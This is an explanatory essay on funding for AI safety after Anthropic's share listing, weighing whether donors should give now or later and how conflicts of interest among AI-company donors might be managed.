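The critics are right about food banks, which can use more money without inventing anything. Their argument is weaker for AI safety, because very few of the 1.5 million charities could test whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon. If 1 per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, it would pay for about 3,700 person-years of work annually at the Long-Term Future Fund's old costs, but the whole field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022. A shortage of organisations, and of grantmakers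 to find them, does constrain AI safety.

Other readers doubted that the money would arrive at all. One recalled asking Bill Gates at a dinner, before Gates was married, why he hadn't given away much of his fortune. Gates said he was putting all his energy into building Microsoft and would put the same energy into giving his money away later, which he did. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of danger around AI should make this group of donors move faster. Gates could still carry out his plans to fight malaria after a 20-year delay, but a gift to AI safety could be useless if it came that late.

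### Should donors give now or wait?

In December 2025 a donor who runs a biosecurity project explained online why he was thinking of giving more than the half of his income he usually gives. He expected Anthropic's staff to become rich soon and to fund many of the causes he cared about. The groups he wanted to support might then have more money than they could use well, so his own gifts would do more good before then.

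In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. He can give it all now or half each year. Giving the second $100,000 now would raise this year's budget by 9 per cent, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million. Giving it next year would raise that year's budget by only 1 per cent, from $10 million to $10.1 million. Early money also helps a charity hire and train people, so that it can use the larger sums later. He regretted not giving more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

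The example assumes that the new money will certainly come. Let *p* be the chance that it does, and suppose that if it doesn't, the charity gets $1 million again next year. If doubling a charity's budget halves the value of the next dollar, a dollar saved until next year does this much good compared with a dollar given now:

0.1*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.9*p*

At a 50 per cent chance, the saved dollar is worth 55 cents, so waiting makes sense only if investment returns and better information make each dollar at least 1.8 times as useful. At a 20 per cent chance, 1.2 times is enough. The conclusion depends heavily on *p*, and the people who replied to him disagreed about it.

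One person put the chance that Anthropic would never sell shares to the public at 50 per cent. The listing has since settled that question, but not the doubts that others raised. One had seen very few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall, and expected many of Anthropic's staff to find reasons to keep the money. Another suggested that the staff might spread their gifts over many years, partly because US law limits how much a person can deduct each year.

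A more technical objection, in another reply, was that big funders such as Coefficient Giving can move money between years. If they had seen the wave coming, they would have spent more before it and less after it, until a dollar did about as much good in any year. An individual would then gain little by hurrying. This is sound in theory, and Coefficient did speed up. Alexander Berger said in July 2026 that it wanted to spend faster, partly because of these trends. But Coefficient also said it was short of staff, so it probably couldn't have moved money forward as smoothly as the theory requires.

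Another person asked which causes the new money would reach. Anthropic's staff will probably give little to campaigns to pause AI development, so the argument for giving soon hardly applies to donors who want to fund those. It applies more to donors who want to fund interpretability research, which Anthropic itself does, because they can expect a lot of new money to arrive.

By Manifund's figures, AI safety's listed funding is rising from $566 million in 2025 to $1,852 million in 2026, a factor of about 3.3. Suppose a donor invested $100,000 for a year instead of donating it, and earned 15 per cent. Under the same assumption about the value of the next dollar, the resulting $115,000 would now do only about a third as much good as the original $100,000 would have done in 2025.

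The argument was good advice for its author, but the Anthropic shareholders whose money he was expecting turned out to do better by waiting. Protos reports that investors paid $14.10 a share in September 2025 and the public paid $83 in November 2026, almost six times as much. Even after allowing for the extra funding, the same shares would do about 1.8 times as much good now as in September 2025.

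Nobody could have known that in advance. Anthropic's staff were also taking a larger risk than ordinary investors. If the company had failed, their shares would have lost most of their value just as AI safety groups lost the money they were expecting.

Donors' views about how soon powerful AI will arrive can matter more than any of this. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance each year that AI will pass the point where outside work can still affect the outcome. Money kept for three years then has only a 51 per cent chance of arriving in time, so to be worth keeping it must do about twice as much good if it does. A donor who puts the yearly chance at 2 per cent loses little by waiting, and may learn which research methods work, which groups are well run and which gaps the new donors leave open.

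Charities face a similar choice. The anti-poverty group GiveDirectly has spent months removing obstacles to rapid growth. For example, recipients need phones to get their payments, so it has invested in a supply chain that can provide many more of them. This work is useful even if the boom brings in less money than expected. Hiring 50 researchers because of pledges that donors can revoke would be much riskier, as the groups that relied on FTX discovered.

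Donors who want to prepare for the new money can follow the same rule. They can pay for training, management and a plan for using another $5 million, all of which would help a good organisation even if that money never arrives. Donors who give early should also check that organisations receive the money early, because paying into a donor-advised fund this year and choosing recipients in 2030 has the same effect on AI safety as waiting until 2030 to give.

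### Will these donors pay for criticism?

Anthropic employees who give away some of their shares usually keep others, which would lose much of their value if a campaign to halt AI development succeeded. These donors therefore have a financial reason not to fund such campaigns, and perhaps also not to fund strict evaluators or groups that lobby for costly rules.

That reason is weaker than it looks for one donor making one gift. Suppose an employee still has $5 million in shares and gives $100,000 to a campaign for a halt. If the gift raised the chance of the share price halving by one in 10,000, the employee would lose $250 on average, which won't deter someone willing to give away $100,000.

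Donors' beliefs probably matter more. People who think nobody should build more advanced AI seldom take jobs at Anthropic, and employees who come to that view often leave. Those who stay tend to share the company's view that it can make AI safer by building it carefully and studying the results. They would probably fund technical research in good faith even if they owned no shares. Critics fear that AI safety would then come to mean whatever Anthropic's supporters think it means, and that people who want to stop AI development would be pushed out of the field.

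Donors can also influence people without making a threat or even a request, and grantees may change their behaviour before they receive any money. A charity that hopes for a large gift from Anthropic's staff may soften a report about the company. Forum users who hope for a grant may decide not to publish an argument for a pause. One critic worries that an adviser might stop recommending pause campaigns to its other clients, because a client from an AI company could feel that their own gifts were freeing up money for the campaigns.

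But people who build advanced models may choose technical projects better than outsiders would, because they see dangerous behaviour early and know which safety tests are easy to cheat. They also don't all agree with one another or with their bosses. The backlash among OpenAI's staff against Greg Brockman's political giving shows that employees can oppose spending that would benefit their company. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, roughly half of them in the matching programme, so it could produce more than 2,000 donors with their own opinions.

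Anthropic's political giving also provides some evidence. When Anthropic announced its support for Public First Action, it argued that effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself. The policies it listed include making AI companies more open about how they manage risks and opposing any federal law that overrides state rules without stronger safeguards. A company that wanted only to protect its profits probably wouldn't fund all of this. But the list also includes export controls on AI chips, which would slow some of Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the regulation Anthropic supports targets specific dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. So Anthropic has shown that it will pay for some limits on AI companies, but not that it would pay for a campaign to close its own business.

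An AI company's gifts to charities that have nothing to do with AI can also serve its own interests. Fortune (2026) describes Claude Corps, a programme that pays fellows and gives at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant and free credits to use Claude. The hosts may benefit a great deal, but they may also become paying customers when the credits run out and be slower to criticise the company whose tools they rely on.

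The Public Benefit Fund raises a different problem, because Anthropic's board controls it. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts say the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is helping society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when the public benefit gets expensive. A large grant to a group investigating Anthropic would also be such a test. Anthropic has an unusual protection in a trust that can elect and remove a majority of its directors, and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The people in charge of the fund may therefore be less concerned with the share price than an ordinary board, though how much this helps will depend on what they fund.

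A conflict of interest among individual donors doesn't have to distort the whole field. If Anthropic's staff pay for most interpretability research, Coefficient and other funders can move some of their money to outside inspectors and critics. But this works only if the other funders are independent enough to choose those groups, and many of them have ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz invested in the company early. Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Protos reports that both sold shares in a company-arranged sale in April 2026.

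### Safeguards

The Astralis Foundation has the strictest rule, refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. This independence means giving up a growing amount of potential funding, because Anthropic's staff have billions of dollars to give. The rule is probably right for groups that inspect AI companies or lobby for laws about them. A university lab that publishes its methods and data has less to gain from it, because readers can check the work regardless of who paid for it.

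Money from AI companies and their staff is harder to refuse when it arrives through a donor-advised fund, because donors can ask the fund not to reveal their names. A charity that wants to avoid this money has to ask the fund where each large anonymous gift came from, and decline the gift if the fund won't say.

Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to remove their own conflict of interest by giving up their Anthropic shares. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they moved the stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. If the nonprofit is a malaria charity, this avoids the conflict as well as Coefficient's default rule does, which sends shares from its own AI investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. If it funds AI policy, the conflict has moved to the nonprofit. Moskovitz and Tuna haven't disclosed the recipient, so outsiders can't tell whether the conflict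 remains.

Even a complete transfer does not remove friendships, marriages and shared beliefs. Coefficient can deal with some of these by keeping staff with close ties to Anthropic out of decisions about groups that study or criticise the company.

One proposal is for AI safety organisations to publish how much of their income comes from people who work at leading AI companies or hold much of their wealth in AI shares. This would cost little, and readers of a report on Anthropic could see whether Anthropic's staff had paid for it. Some people also want grantmakers and prominent researchers to disclose their investments. One forum user admitted that a 3 per cent rise in his brokerage account made him happier than news that dangerous AI was further away than he had thought.

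A charity that receives Anthropic shares should normally sell them as soon as it can. If it keeps $10 million of them as a reserve, its survival depends partly on the company's success, and its staff have a new reason to hope regulators leave Anthropic alone. Selling also protects the charity from a fall in the share price.

A pooled fund could let AI company staff support work they would hesitate to choose themselves. Donors would give up any say over the grants, the managers would own no AI shares, and the fund would publish every grant to a critic or evaluator. An employee who thinks outside criticism is healthy could then support it without picking the critics. Contributions to the fund would also show how many of Anthropic's new donors are willing to pay for scrutiny they can't control.
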